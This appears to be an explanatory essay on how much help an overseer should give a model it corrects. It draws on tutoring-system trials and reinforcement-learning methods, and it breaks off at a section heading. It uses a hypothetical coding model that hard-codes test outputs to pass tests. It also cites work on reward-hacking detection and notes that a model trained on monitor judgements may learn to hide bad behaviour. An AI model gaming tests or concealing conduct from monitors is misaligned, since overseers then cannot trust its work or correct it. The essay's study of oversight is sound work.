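# How much help an overseer should give a model it is trying to correct

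## Overseers, learners and the amount of help

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges a model's work and gives feedback meant to change its behaviour. The model is also an AI system, usually a language model, which is a program that produces text or computer code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. When the model makes a mistake, the overseer must decide how much to disclose. It can say only that the answer is wrong, point to the faulty step, explain the rule the model broke, or write out the correct answer. More help tends to produce a correct answer sooner, but the model may not do better work afterwards without help.

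Research on how much help to give a learner comes from studies of human students working with computer tutors and from newer training experiments with language models. We use "learner" for both students and models, though they take in help by very different means.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind, expect supervision to become harder as the gap between a model's abilities and its overseer's widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI in oversight rather than rely on people alone. An overseer that has fallen behind may still be able to see that a program cheats but no longer be able to write one that does the job properly.

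An overseer can give a hint before or during an attempt, or feedback after it. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hint as support that nudges a learner's reasoning in a productive direction, usually on request. When giving feedback, the overseer can respond to the error the learner made, but when giving a hint in advance, the overseer has to anticipate the error.

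### The ladder of help

Suppose an overseer asks a coding model for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and supplies three tests. The function should return 2 for [3, 1, 2], 4 for [5, 5, 4] and 9 for [10, 7, 9, 8]. The model writes a function that returns the expected answer if its input is one of these three lists, and 0 otherwise. This function passes all three tests, but for [6, 2] it returns 0 instead of 2.

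Programmers call this hard-coding the expected outputs. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in programming tasks, counts code as reward hacking when it returns set outputs for known test inputs without solving the general problem. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) lists several forms of hard-coding: lookup tables, dictionaries, chains of if-statements, and functions that return one test's expected output whatever the input.

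An overseer who reads the code could respond at any of five levels.

| Level of help | What it reveals | What the overseer would say about the hard-coded function |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the answer is acceptable | "This solution is wrong." |
| Location of the error | Where the fault lies | "The fault is in the lines that compare the input with three fixed lists." |
| Principle | The rule that the answer broke | "A solution has to work on inputs that the tests do not contain." |
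| Next step | The first move towards a right answer | "Delete those comparisons and start by removing duplicates from the list." |
| Full correction | The whole answer | "Replace the body with `return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`." |

A model given only the bare verdict could make many different repairs, including bad ones such as speeding up the code or adding a fourth list to match against. The verdict also contradicts the tests, so an overseer who looks only at test results will never give it. Naming the location narrows the possible repairs, but the model can still comply by moving the same three answers into a dictionary elsewhere in the file. After the next-step message, the model still has to sort the numbers and pick the right one, while the full correction only has to be copied.

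Of the five messages, only the principle applies word for word to other programming tasks, though it reveals almost nothing about second-largest numbers. The ladder ranks help by how much of the present solution it gives away, not by how much of it a learner can use on the next problem. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) contains a detailed example of help at the level of a principle. In two of its experimental conditions, the model's workspace holds a written policy under which an approach counts as reward hacking if it would fail on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment. The policy also forbids tampering with the tests and fabricating results.

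An overseer needs judgement even to give a verdict. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation* does not count code as cheating if it handles small inputs separately as part of a real algorithm, or if it is just wrong or unfinished. *EvilGenie* goes further and accepts that code that recognises particular inputs and returns precomputed answers may be a valid optimisation. The policy file makes no such exception for code that detects which test is running. An overseer that treats every special case as cheating will punish legitimate code, and the more specific its help, the more a mistaken diagnosis will mislead the model.

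*UCO* (2025), a method for training language models to teach, divides help differently, into five levels: an open question that prompts reflection, a general direction, the relevant concept, step-by-step instructions, and a complete solution to a similar problem. Because that solution is to a similar problem, the learner still has to adapt it and can't just copy it.

### How a computer tutor gives help

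Intelligent tutoring systems have used such ladders for decades. These programs set problems, check each step a student takes and offer hints. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) describes them as two nested loops. The outer loop chooses the next task, and the inner loop runs once for each on-screen action that moves the solution forward, such as typing one line of an equation. Simpler teaching software has no inner loop and checks only the final answer. Developers who train models face much the same choice when they decide between an outcome reward, which scores only the final result, and step rewards, which score the work along the way.

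Andes, a tutor for introductory college physics, illustrates the inner loop. It colours correct steps green and incorrect ones red. For most errors it offers nothing more until the student clicks a help button, and then it gives a sequence of hints that start weak and get stronger. In VanLehn's example, a descending elevator is slowing down, and the first hint points this out. The second gives the general rule that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its velocity. The third applies the rule: the elevator's velocity points down, so its acceleration points up. The last, the bottom-out hint, tells the student to draw the acceleration vector straight up. LearnLab's *Hint sequence* explains that the student controls how many hints to see. One button, typically "Explain more" or "Next", shows the next hint, and another closes the hints and returns the student to the problem.

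SQL-Tutor, which teaches a language for querying databases, waits until the student submits an answer, then reports only how many mistakes there are. Each further submission raises the level of help by one: the tutor flags a faulty part of the query, describes the error in general terms, describes it in more detail, and finally describes every error. After that, a student who wants the corrected part or the complete solution has to choose it from a menu. This is close to the ladder above, except that the student has to ask for the full answer.

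Feedback and hints are hard to separate in practice. VanLehn imagines an algebra student who turns 2 + 3x = 20 into 5x = 20. A tutor might first mark the step wrong, then ask whether adding 2 and 3 was appropriate, then explain that multiplication takes precedence, then suggest subtracting 2 from both sides, and finally give the line 3x = 20 − 2. The messages move from the error to the next step, and the explanation of precedence addresses both about equally.

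These levels of help also require different abilities from the tutor. A program that can only tell right steps from wrong ones can only give verdicts. To hint at the next step, it needs a way to choose a good one, and to explain an error, it needs information about which errors students make and why. Similarly, automatic tests can give a model millions of verdicts, but an overseer has to understand what went wrong to offer a principle or a diagnosis.

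A tutor can adjust how much help it gives as the student works. VanLehn reports that a 1978 study of human tutors by Wood, Wood and Middleton found that effective tutors choose their first hint based on how the student has recently done, rather than always starting with the weakest. For example, if a student starts at the second of five hints and needs the fourth, the tutor starts at the third next time. If the second hint is enough, the tutor next starts at the first. Fading is a more gradual adjustment, in which the tutor reduces its help as the student improves. Nearly all tutoring systems used hint sequences when VanLehn wrote, but he found little research comparing them with other ways of hinting, so their popularity is weak evidence that they teach well.

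### Three ways for help to reach a model

A student may remember a good hint a week later, but whether a model retains any of an overseer's help depends on how the overseer gives it.

Text in a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. If a user sends any of the five messages about the hard-coded function in a chat, the model can use it to improve its answer in that conversation. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so the correction is lost unless someone saves the message and supplies it again. A policy file in a model's workspace works the same way, as long as nobody trains the model on the resulting attempts.

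An overseer or an automatic test assigns a score to each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The change outlasts the training session, even if it isn't the one the overseer wanted. On the ladder of help, a single score is a verdict, while scores for separate steps also show where the error is.

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scaffold" for text that developers add to a model's prompt during training and remove during evaluation, such as a strategy, a hint or part of a solution. The model attempts the task with the scaffold in its prompt, and its weights are updated based on the attempt's score, not on how well it reproduces the scaffold. Any lasting benefit therefore depends on whether the behaviour it learned with the scaffold carries over to prompts without it.

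This differs from imitation, in which developers train the model directly on someone else's correct answers. Imitation is usually called distillation when the answers come from a stronger model. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep the stronger model's answers in the prompt and out of the weight update, arguing that a small model forced to match a much larger one tends to memorise answers and lose general ability.

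### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Many recent experiments with scaffolds use group-relative reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, and the algorithm scores each one. It then calculates each rollout's advantage, usually by subtracting the group's mean score from the rollout's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm reinforces rollouts that scored above the group's average and discourages those that scored below it.

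If two of eight rollouts are correct and score 1 while the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58, so training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. The algorithm learns from differences between scores within a group. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the scores don't change the weights.

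*Scaf-GRPO* (2025) uses the term "learning cliff" for tasks on which every rollout fails. It adds increasingly concrete hints to the prompt until the model produces a correct solution, then replaces one of the failed attempts with that solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that a scaffold strong enough to make every rollout succeed leaves no training signal, as does one too weak to help. Groups that mix successes and failures are most common when the model succeeds about half the time, so the right amount of help depends on what the model can already do and changes during training.

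If the tests alone set the score, a hard-coded rollout passes and earns a positive advantage, while an honest attempt with a small bug earns a negative one, so training makes the model hard-code more often. An overseer who reads the code and gives every hard-coded solution a zero can correct this as long as some rollouts in the group are honest and correct. If the model hard-codes every time, all the scores are zero and the overseer's disapproval has no effect. Lee and colleagues point out more generally that when every rollout in a group fails, the wrong approach they share goes unpunished. Even an accurate verdict can therefore correct only a model that sometimes gets the answer right. Otherwise the overseer has to give more help than a verdict, at least until some rollouts succeed.

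### What to measure

A trial of help can measure how well the learner does with the help, how well it does after the help is removed, whether any improvement transfers to different tasks, and how long any improvement lasts.

Suppose a model writes general code rather than hard-coded answers on 30 per cent of tasks. Its developers add the principle from the ladder to the training prompt, and the rate rises to 90 per cent. When they remove the principle, the rate drops to 35. The model shows dependence, meaning that it performs well with help and poorly without it. A second training run that reached only 70 per cent with the principle but stayed at 65 without it would have taught the model far more, although the first run would look better to anyone who measured only performance with the principle in the prompt.

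Transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from the ones the learner had help with. For the coding model, a near test would be a new kind of programming problem. A more distant test would be a request to analyse data, where the corresponding cheat is inventing plausible results without doing the computation. Experimenters often test transfer by choosing benchmarks that differ from the training tasks. For example, Lee and colleagues train on questions about images and then also test on text-only and video questions.

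Persistence is improvement that lasts through a delay in a person or through further training in a model. The definitions differ because time alone does not change a model's weights, but later training can. A model that has stopped hard-coding, for example, may start again when developers next train it on tasks with weak tests.

Success with help is misleading partly because the help may have supplied the solution. A tutor with bottom-out hints, which give the answer, can get nearly any student through nearly any problem, so a high completion rate is weak evidence of learning. Some students exploit this by clicking through the hints to the answer, which researchers call gaming the system. A model can end up in a similar position without any such intent, because when a training prompt contains most of a solution, the model can succeed by finishing it and never learn to start one.

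A correct answer also doesn't show how the learner reached it. VanLehn gives the example of 3(x − 3) = 3. One student expands the bracket, another divides both sides by 3, and a third tries 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until one works. All three enter x = 4, which is all the tutor sees. The hard-coded function raises the same difficulty because the tests check only its outputs. VanLehn leaves open whether a tutor should count the help it gave as evidence that the student has learned something or that the student lacks the knowledge.

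Help can also make some skills unnecessary. A student whose tutor marks every step immediately doesn't need to check the work, and a student who can always ask for a hint never has to recover from being lost. The student will need both skills when the tutor is gone, but the score during tutoring measures neither. Shah and colleagues raise a more troubling possibility for models. If developers use a monitor's judgements as a training signal, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor and keep doing it.

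### The assistance dilemma

Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, named the central problem the "assistance dilemma". *Assistance dilemma*, a glossary entry from LearnLab, a learning-science research centre in Pittsburgh, defines it as the question of when instruction should give students help and when it should withhold it. With less help, students have to generate and construct knowledge themselves, but they may flounder and waste time. More help gives them information they would not have produced alone, but they may engage less and form no lasting memory of it.

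The entry connects the dilemma with the long debate between advocates of direct instruction and of discovery, and suggests that neither side will win. It calls for researchers to identify the dimensions along which help can vary and then find the best setting for a given goal and state of knowledge. On that view, no single amount of help is always best, and a trial that favours one level for beginners may be consistent with another that favours a different level for advanced students.

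Educators already had terms for matching help to the learner. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) traces them to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose "zone of proximal development" is the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with support. Wood, Bruner and Ross later described scaffolding, temporary support that helps a learner across that zone and fades as competence grows. Scaffolding works only if the teacher can judge the learner's current ability, and too much of it may hinder independence.

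Recent work on training models openly borrows these ideas. Zhang and colleagues cite both Vygotsky and Wood. Lee and colleagues named their method after the zone of proximal development and gave the zone a numerical boundary. A question counts as hard while fewer than half of the model's rollouts succeed, and it leaves the practice pool once half do. *UCO* estimates which level of hint the learner can comfortably handle, then rewards the teaching model for giving one level less. VanLehn suggests in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that people who teach an agent or a robot might use the methods they use with human students.

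What works for students may not work for models. A student can refuse a hint, ask for another or think about it later, while a model in training gets whatever the prompt contains. A student may also learn a good deal from a fully worked solution, but under group-relative training a model learns nothing from a prompt so helpful that every rollout succeeds.

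## Classroom and laboratory trials of how much help to give

Koedinger and Aleven's 2007 paper *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* reviews experiments with intelligent tutoring systems from Carnegie Mellon University that check each of a student's steps against a model of how a competent student would solve the problem. These tutors suit experiments on help because a researcher can change one kind of message while keeping the problems the same. In a typical trial, groups of students use different versions of the same tutor and then take a test without help.

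### Feedback on each step

The LISP tutor taught university students to program in LISP, a language in which programmers nest functions inside one another. Corbett and Anderson (2001) compared four versions of the tutor in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*. Every student attempted the same exercises over five increasingly difficult lessons, then took one test on paper and another in an ordinary LISP programming environment.

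| Version | Help during the exercises | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | The tutor explained each error at once and made the student correct it before going on | 55% |
| Error flagging | The tutor put each error in bold, and the student decided when to fix it and whether to ask for an explanation | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | The tutor stayed silent until the student asked, then explained the first error | 58% |
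| No step feedback | The student could ask only whether the solution was correct | 43% |

The small differences among the first three groups could easily be due to chance, but all three did reliably better than the fourth. Students in the fourth group got only a verdict, the lowest level of help, and left a quarter of the exercises unsolved, while the other students had to reach a working solution to every exercise. Step feedback may have raised test scores simply by getting students through more exercises, and the trial can't separate that effect from anything the messages taught directly.

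Help made a larger difference to speed. Students with immediate feedback finished first, followed by those with flagged errors and then those with feedback on demand. Students without step feedback took about three times as long as the fastest group, even though they left a quarter of the work unsolved. The trial used a fixed set of exercises, so the faster students gained nothing from finishing early, but a teacher with a fixed number of lessons could use the time saved for more practice.

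Students also made little use of the control they had. When the tutor flagged an error, they fixed it immediately 80 per cent of the time, much as the immediate version would have forced them to. Those who could ask for feedback waited until they had a complete draft in 90 per cent of exercises. In practice, the trial compared feedback on each step with feedback on a finished draft, so it is weak evidence about students who manage their own help with any care. *Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) cites the trial among its evidence that adapting instruction to the student makes these systems more effective. The fourth group's low score fits that claim, but speed is the only reason from the trial to prefer one of the first three versions over the others.

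### Explanations of errors

In 1989 Anderson, Conrad and Corbett reported an experiment on how much the LISP tutor's explanations helped students. One group read an explanation of each error. The tutor told the other group only that a step was wrong and, where necessary, what the correct step was. Students who read explanations made errors on 15 per cent of steps, compared with 22 per cent for the other group, and fixed 65 per cent of their errors at the first attempt, compared with 38 per cent.

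Students who read explanations of the principle made fewer mistakes during practice than those given only the correct answer, but both groups learned about the same amount. Those who read explanations scored 90 per cent on a quiz straight after the exercises, and the others scored 91. On the final exam the scores were 76 and 80 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. An overseer who judged the explanations by performance during practice would have overrated them.

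McKendree found the same pattern in her first study of a geometry tutor, where explanatory messages sped up students' progress but had no lasting benefit. She then rewrote the messages to address the particular problems more closely. In a second study, published in 1990, students who received the new messages did better during practice and on the final test. Some students without the messages had finished the exercises without correcting their misunderstandings.

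The amount of practice may explain why the two tutors gave different results. The LISP students solved enough problems to reach a high level with or without explanations, whereas the geometry students had a short, fixed course. If so, a good explanation replaces some practice and raises test scores only when practice is scarce. The wording must also matter, because McKendree's less specific messages produced no lasting gain with the same tutor. Length doesn't seem to help. In a 1989 study of an algebra tutor, Lewis found that students did slightly better with terse messages than with longer ones, though the difference was not significant.

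A tutor can also ask the student to supply the principle. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, describe such a trial, which Aleven and Koedinger published in 2002. High-school students using a geometry tutor had to name the theorem behind each step, either by typing it or by picking it from a glossary, and the tutor told them whether they were right. A comparison group used the standard tutor, which asked only for numerical answers. Both groups had the same amount of time, so the students who named theorems solved about half as many steps.

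The two groups did equally well on ordinary problems. The students who had named theorems did better when the test asked for reasons, which is unsurprising since only they had practised giving them. They also did better on problems that lacked the information needed to find an angle, which neither group had seen before. A student who assumes that two angles are equal because they look equal will get these problems wrong. A test containing only the kind of problem the students had practised would have missed this benefit, which is a form of transfer.

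The tutor's feedback on the explanations seems to have been important. When Aleven and Koedinger tried a version that let students write explanations in their own words but never checked them, students mostly ignored the request to explain and wrote very few good explanations.

### Time to notice a mistake

Researchers studying how people learn physical movements had proposed the "guidance hypothesis", that learners who get immediate feedback may not learn to catch their own errors. In *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, Schooler and Anderson (1990) tested this idea in three experiments with LISP beginners. On the first day, a tutor gave students feedback either at each error or only after they had completed an expression. On the second day, the students solved new problems without the tutor's feedback.

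In the first experiment, students with immediate feedback finished the training about 40 per cent faster and did no worse the next day. But the delayed version gave students little chance to check their work. Feedback appeared as soon as they filled the last gap, and the editing program deleted correct parts of an expression along with the faulty function. Students corrected only 7 per cent of their errors before the tutor intervened.

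For the second experiment, Schooler and Anderson improved the editor and held back feedback until the student pressed a key to submit the answer. Students in the delayed group now corrected 37 per cent of their errors themselves during training. The next day they made an average of 22 errors, against 45 for the students who had received immediate feedback, and took about two-thirds as long. The gap was similar in the third experiment, with 18 errors against 34. Students trained with delayed feedback also corrected 34 per cent of their own errors on that test, compared with 14 per cent for the others.

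A transcript of one student thinking aloud suggests how immediate feedback can interfere. He wanted the second item of a list. In this version of LISP, `tail` removes a list's first item and `head` returns it, so he needed the head of the tail. He had both functions in mind but entered `tail` first, and the tutor prompted him for `head` instead. He complied without knowing why, lost his plan, and was puzzled when the tutor then prompted him for `tail`, saying, "So since it wants tail, I'll give it tail." He stopped to work out why the expression was correct only when it was nearly complete. He made no errors on later problems of the same kind, so the feedback did teach him something, but only because he paused to think about it, which he didn't have to do to finish the exercise.

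These results seem to conflict with Corbett and Anderson's, in which immediate feedback did no harm. The disagreement may be partly due to how the studies measured performance. Corbett and Anderson scored the proportion of answers that were correct, while Schooler and Anderson counted every error on the way to an answer, including those that students later fixed. A student who has never had to look for mistakes could do much worse on the second measure than on the first. Schooler and Anderson also used small samples, with 32 students in each of the last two experiments, and in the third they divided the students among eight combinations of training and test.

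Mathan and Koedinger (2005), in *Fostering the Intelligent Novice*, argue that designers should think less about when a tutor gives feedback and more about which behaviour it treats as an error. While an expert writes a correct formula at once, an "intelligent novice" may make a reasonable mistake but notices and corrects it. A tutor that aims to produce intelligent novices lets some mistakes through, then helps the student reason about them.

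They tested this with adults doing temporary work, who learned to write spreadsheet formulas. In one exercise, the student multiplies a fixed hourly wage by several numbers of hours. The reference to the wage needs a dollar sign to keep it fixed. Without one, copying the formula down the column shifts that reference along with the reference to the hours, and the second row shows $6,000 instead of $300. One version of the tutor intervened as soon as the student entered the faulty formula. The other let the student copy it and see the wrong result, then gave hints about what had gone wrong and why.

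After nearly three hours of instruction, the students who had seen the consequences of their errors scored 88 per cent on problems like those they had practised, against 79 per cent for the others. On a transfer test a week later, they scored 74 per cent against 60. Koedinger and colleagues point out that these students were ahead from the start, whereas researchers on memory and motor skills commonly hold that delaying feedback hurts performance at first and helps later.

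The versions differed in the content of their hints as well as the timing, so the trial does not show that delay alone would help. Koedinger and colleagues suspect it wouldn't, and they doubt the method would work as well where mistakes are hard to spot. A wage of $6,000 is obviously wrong, but a faulty step in a long proof may have no visible consequence until someone points it out.

### Hints on request and hints unasked

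A tutor that lets students make mistakes still has to decide whether to wait for them to ask for help. Many students don't ask when they should, which is a reason to give hints automatically. But an uninvited hint may interrupt a student who was about to work out the answer.

Razzaq and Heffernan, in *Hints* (2010), tested the two policies on 72 students aged 12 to 14 at a suburban middle school. The students used ASSISTments, a web-based mathematics tutor, for two algebra topics. On one topic they saw a hint only when they clicked a button, and on the other the tutor displayed a hint whenever they gave a wrong answer. Each sequence of hints ended with a bottom-out hint. The order of topics and policies varied between groups. Every student tried both policies, so the researchers could compare each student's results under the two.

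Among the 61 students who completed both parts, scores rose by about 14 percentage points with hints on request and 4 points with unasked hints. The test had only four problems, so these average gains were about half a problem and a sixth of a problem. The effect size was 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.74, so the true advantage of hints on request could be close to zero or large enough to matter a great deal in a classroom.

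Most of the difference came from students who requested many hints, since those who requested few learned about equally under both policies. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that students who often asked for hints may have known when one would be useful and found unrequested hints distracting, while some of the others may have avoided help they needed. They also note that the students had used hints on request all year and had only one class period to get used to the alternative. The test followed immediately and repeated the pretest problems, so the trial did not measure retention or transfer.

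### Worked examples and what the learner already knows

A worked example is a problem with its complete solution, so it gives students the highest level of help before they attempt anything. McLaren, Lim and Koedinger (2008) ran three studies of students learning stoichiometry, the calculation of quantities in chemical reactions. One group solved problems with a computer tutor, and another alternated worked examples with tutored problems. The students who had examples learned no more than the others but took less time.

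In trials, worked examples have often compared more favorably with unaided problem solving than with problem solving in tutoring software. The software narrows the gap because a student who gets stuck can click through to the bottom-out hint, which gives the solution and so turns the step into a worked example. Reaching the solution through a series of hints does take longer.

The value of an example also depends on how much the learner already knows. Kalyuga, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller (2001) trained apprentices in mechanical trades to write programs for relay circuits, which switch industrial equipment on and off. At first the apprentices learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems. This advantage shrank as they gained experience, and eventually they learned more from solving problems. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect, in which help that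 benefits beginners loses its value for more advanced learners and may hold them back.

The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few items at once. A beginner who searches for a solution may have no capacity left to learn, and an example removes the search. A more advanced learner already knows how to proceed, but has to spend effort reading the example and matching it to that knowledge.

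If the best level of help falls as a student learns, a tutor should gradually reduce it. Renkl, Atkinson, Maier and Staley (2002) tested a way of doing this with worked examples, called fading, in one classroom experiment and two laboratory experiments. Students began with a complete example. The next example left out one step for them to supply, and later ones left out more until the students were solving whole problems. The comparison group received the usual pairs, a complete example followed by a whole problem to solve. Fading led to better results on problems similar to those in training, but the evidence for a benefit on less similar problems was weaker. Removing the last step first worked better than removing the first step first, perhaps because the student then completes a solution before having to start one.

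Both groups in that comparison received help, so the benefit came from withdrawing it gradually over several problems. Everyone also followed the same schedule, whatever their progress.

A classroom trial a few years later suggests the opposite of expertise reversal. In *To Tutor or Not to Tutor* (2009), Razzaq and Heffernan gave 88 eighth-grade students two 20-minute algebra sessions. When students got a problem wrong or asked for help, one version of the tutor led them through it with a question for each step, and the other showed them the full solution. Students with high scores on a practice state exam appeared to gain more from full solutions, while weaker students gained slightly more from the step-by-step questions.

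The evidence for this pattern is thin. Razzaq and Heffernan excluded students who had perfect pretest scores on either topic, which left 54, and the interaction between proficiency and type of help had a p-value of 0.17. If the effect of each type of help did not depend on proficiency, chance would still produce an interaction at least this strong about one time in six. They also report a p-value of 0.006 on a single difficult problem, but the F statistic beside it, 0.460, is far too small to give that value, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

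Even a firm result would not necessarily contradict Kalyuga and his colleagues. The solutions came after an error or a request, so proficient students did not have to read explanations of problems they could already solve. Solutions were also quick to read. On one topic, students completed about 17 problems with solutions and 12 with the questions, and proficient students may have benefited from the extra practice. But an earlier study by the same group fixed the number of problems instead of the time, and stronger students still did better with solutions. This suggests that practice was not the only reason.

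It is hard to say which version gave more help. The full solution revealed more of the answer, but the questions kept students under the tutor's direction for longer and made them respond at every step. A single scale of help combines how much information students receive with how much control the tutor has over their work, and one can increase while the other decreases.

### The case for a middling amount

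Many researchers have nonetheless suggested that the best amount of help lies somewhere in the middle. *How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?* (Borek, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory. University students had to mix two solutions so that the reaction heated them to a chosen temperature. This required discovering that the temperature rise is proportional to the solutions' concentration, not to their volume.

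Each student had 40 minutes with one of three versions and then took a test with standard exercises and two open questions on the underlying concepts.

| Level of help | What students received | Standard exercises | Conceptual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A verdict on the final solution, and the right answer if theirs was wrong | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Medium | Three levels of hint on request, and a message if they went far off track | 0.63 | 0.62 |
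| High | An instruction before every step, and a correction whenever they departed from it | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The scores are proportions of the maximum. The groups scored almost the same on the standard exercises. The medium-help group did better on the conceptual questions, most clearly among students who had done well on the pretest. Borek and colleagues suggest that these students may have been better at judging when they needed a hint, or more motivated because they could make their own decisions. A student in the high-help group complained that following the instructions was "like communist chemistry", while one who got little help wrote, "It makes me feel really stupid."

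But the trial has a serious weakness. Technical problems removed 63 of the 150 students, all from the medium and high groups, leaving 47 students in the low group, 16 in the medium group and 23 in the high group. Borek and colleagues maintain that the losses did not affect the random assignment. But the low group used the basic software without the added tutor, so the risk of losing a student depended on the version, and the other two groups lost roughly three in five of their students. If the failures were more likely for students who worked in a particular way, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

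The researchers then removed seven more students because they scored very low on the final test, the outcome the help was supposed to affect. Borek and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.007 for the conceptual questions, but their F statistic corresponds to about 0.027. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is less impressive for a result from a group of 16.

The groups differed in more than the amount of help they received. The high-help version rejected correct steps taken out of the prescribed order. Its students may have learned less because the tutor overruled sound decisions, and a version that explained every step but accepted any valid path might have done better. The low-help students had to devise their own approaches to the main task, while the other two groups worked through set subtasks.

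Borek and colleagues count the stoichiometry studies as further support, since alternating examples and problems falls between giving only examples and giving only problems. But in those studies, alternating saved time without increasing learning. Corbett and Anderson's trial doesn't support the idea either. Error flagging and feedback on demand both lie between immediate correction and no step feedback, and neither produced significantly higher scores than immediate correction.

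A more basic problem is that researchers can describe nearly any successful method as giving a moderate amount of help if they compare it with one that gives more and another that gives less. Without a common scale for different kinds of help, they can't use the claim to predict which new method will work. Koedinger and others later proposed a formula that weighs the benefits of help against its drawbacks, partly to make such predictions possible.

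The best amount of help also depends on the outcome being measured. Immediate feedback was fastest in the LISP trials, but Schooler and Anderson's students made fewer errors the next day if they had received less of it. In Anderson, Conrad and Corbett's experiment, explanations reduced mistakes during practice but did not improve exam results. Naming theorems helped geometry students with unfamiliar problems but not with familiar ones. A designer who mainly wants to save classroom time could reasonably build a tutor that gives more help than one who wants students to catch their own errors.

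### Longer delays and other subjects

Few of these trials tested students after a meaningful delay. Schooler and Anderson waited one day and Mathan and Koedinger a week. Both found an advantage in letting students make and examine mistakes, but schools expect knowledge to last for months. The chemistry students took their test within the same hour as their training. The LISP experiment on explanations had a later test, the final exam, which showed no benefit.

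Small groups make the negative results as uncertain as the positive ones. A trial with eight or sixteen students per group can miss a moderate difference, so finding no significant difference does not establish that two levels of help are equally good. The nearly identical scores in Corbett and Anderson's trial make a large difference unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one.

The trials covered programming, mathematics, chemistry and spreadsheet formulas, where a tutor can usually tell whether an answer is right. A teacher who comments on an essay has no equivalent of the green or red step, and the student may reasonably dispute the correction. How students used the help is often unclear. Borek and colleagues lost all the log data from their chemistry trial, so they could not tell whether students in the medium group had asked for many hints, read them carefully or hardly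 used them.

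## Pooled results on the detail and frequency of feedback

To try to compensate for the small size of single trials, researchers use meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. This requires a common measure, because one study may score students on an algebra test and another on how accurately they move a lever.

The usual measure is the effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores vary. Suppose students who receive feedback average 66 on a test, students without feedback average 60, and the standard deviation is 15. The effect size is 6/15, or 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with feedback does as well as a student at the 66th percentile of the other group. An effect size of 1 corresponds to the 84th percentile,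 and a negative effect size means the group with feedback did worse.

The effect size depends on how much the participants' scores vary. In a class of similar students with a standard deviation of 10, the same six points would represent no more learning but would give an effect size of 0.6.

### Tutors that respond to smaller pieces of work

Researchers long expected tutoring to work better the more closely the tutor followed the student's reasoning. *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011) calls this the interaction granularity hypothesis. Answer-based tutors check only the final answer, step-based tutors such as Andes check each line, and substep-based tutors also ask about the reasoning behind a line, such as why the student chose a particular equation. A human tutor can step in at any moment.

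Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, write that people in the field commonly believed answer-based tutors raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, intelligent tutoring systems by 1 and human tutors by 2. The last figure comes from a 1984 article by Benjamin Bloom, who relied on two studies by his graduate students. Both studies tested tutoring only in combination with mastery learning, in which students must reach a set standard on one unit before starting the next. Mastery learning alone raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations, and adding tutors raised them by another 0.8.

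VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring experiments found a different pattern. The table takes its figure for human tutors from that review and its averages for computer tutors from a later talk (VanLehn, 2012). Each effect size compares tutored students with students who learned the same material without a tutor.

| Type of tutoring | When the tutor can respond | Results combined | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
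| Answer-based | After the final answer | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based | After each step | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based | During the reasoning behind a step | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human | At any time | 10 | 0.79 |

Step-based tutors had more than twice the effect of answer-based ones, but human tutors did hardly any better than step-based tutors. VanLehn calls this the interaction plateau. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* gives the example of a physics student who can do homework by calling a human tutor who sees the screen, using Andes, or working on paper and entering the answer in WebAssign, a program that checks it and may give a hint. On VanLehn's account, the first two should be equally effective, and both should be more effective than the third.

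The substep-based figure looks more like a drop than a plateau. Kulik and Fletcher point out that newer, more sophisticated tutors seem, apparently paradoxically, no better than the simple programs they were meant to replace. But the subjects, tests and students differed from one row of the table to another, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.40 may have little to do with granularity. The answer-based figure comes from an even older review, published by Kulik and Kulik in 1991. VanLehn also looked at experiments that compared two kinds of tutoring directly, which avoids much of this problem. He concluded that human tutors and both kinds of intelligent tutor were about equally effective.

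Corbett and Anderson's LISP trial supports the lower part of this pattern, since students who could check only whole solutions scored worst. The upper part is also plausible, because many students can work out the rest themselves once a tutor has marked a faulty step, and discussing each thought behind the step may add little. But a step-based tutor usually gives hints as well as marking steps right or wrong, so these averages can't separate the benefit of knowing where an error is from the benefit of the hints.

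### Disagreement among reviews of tutoring

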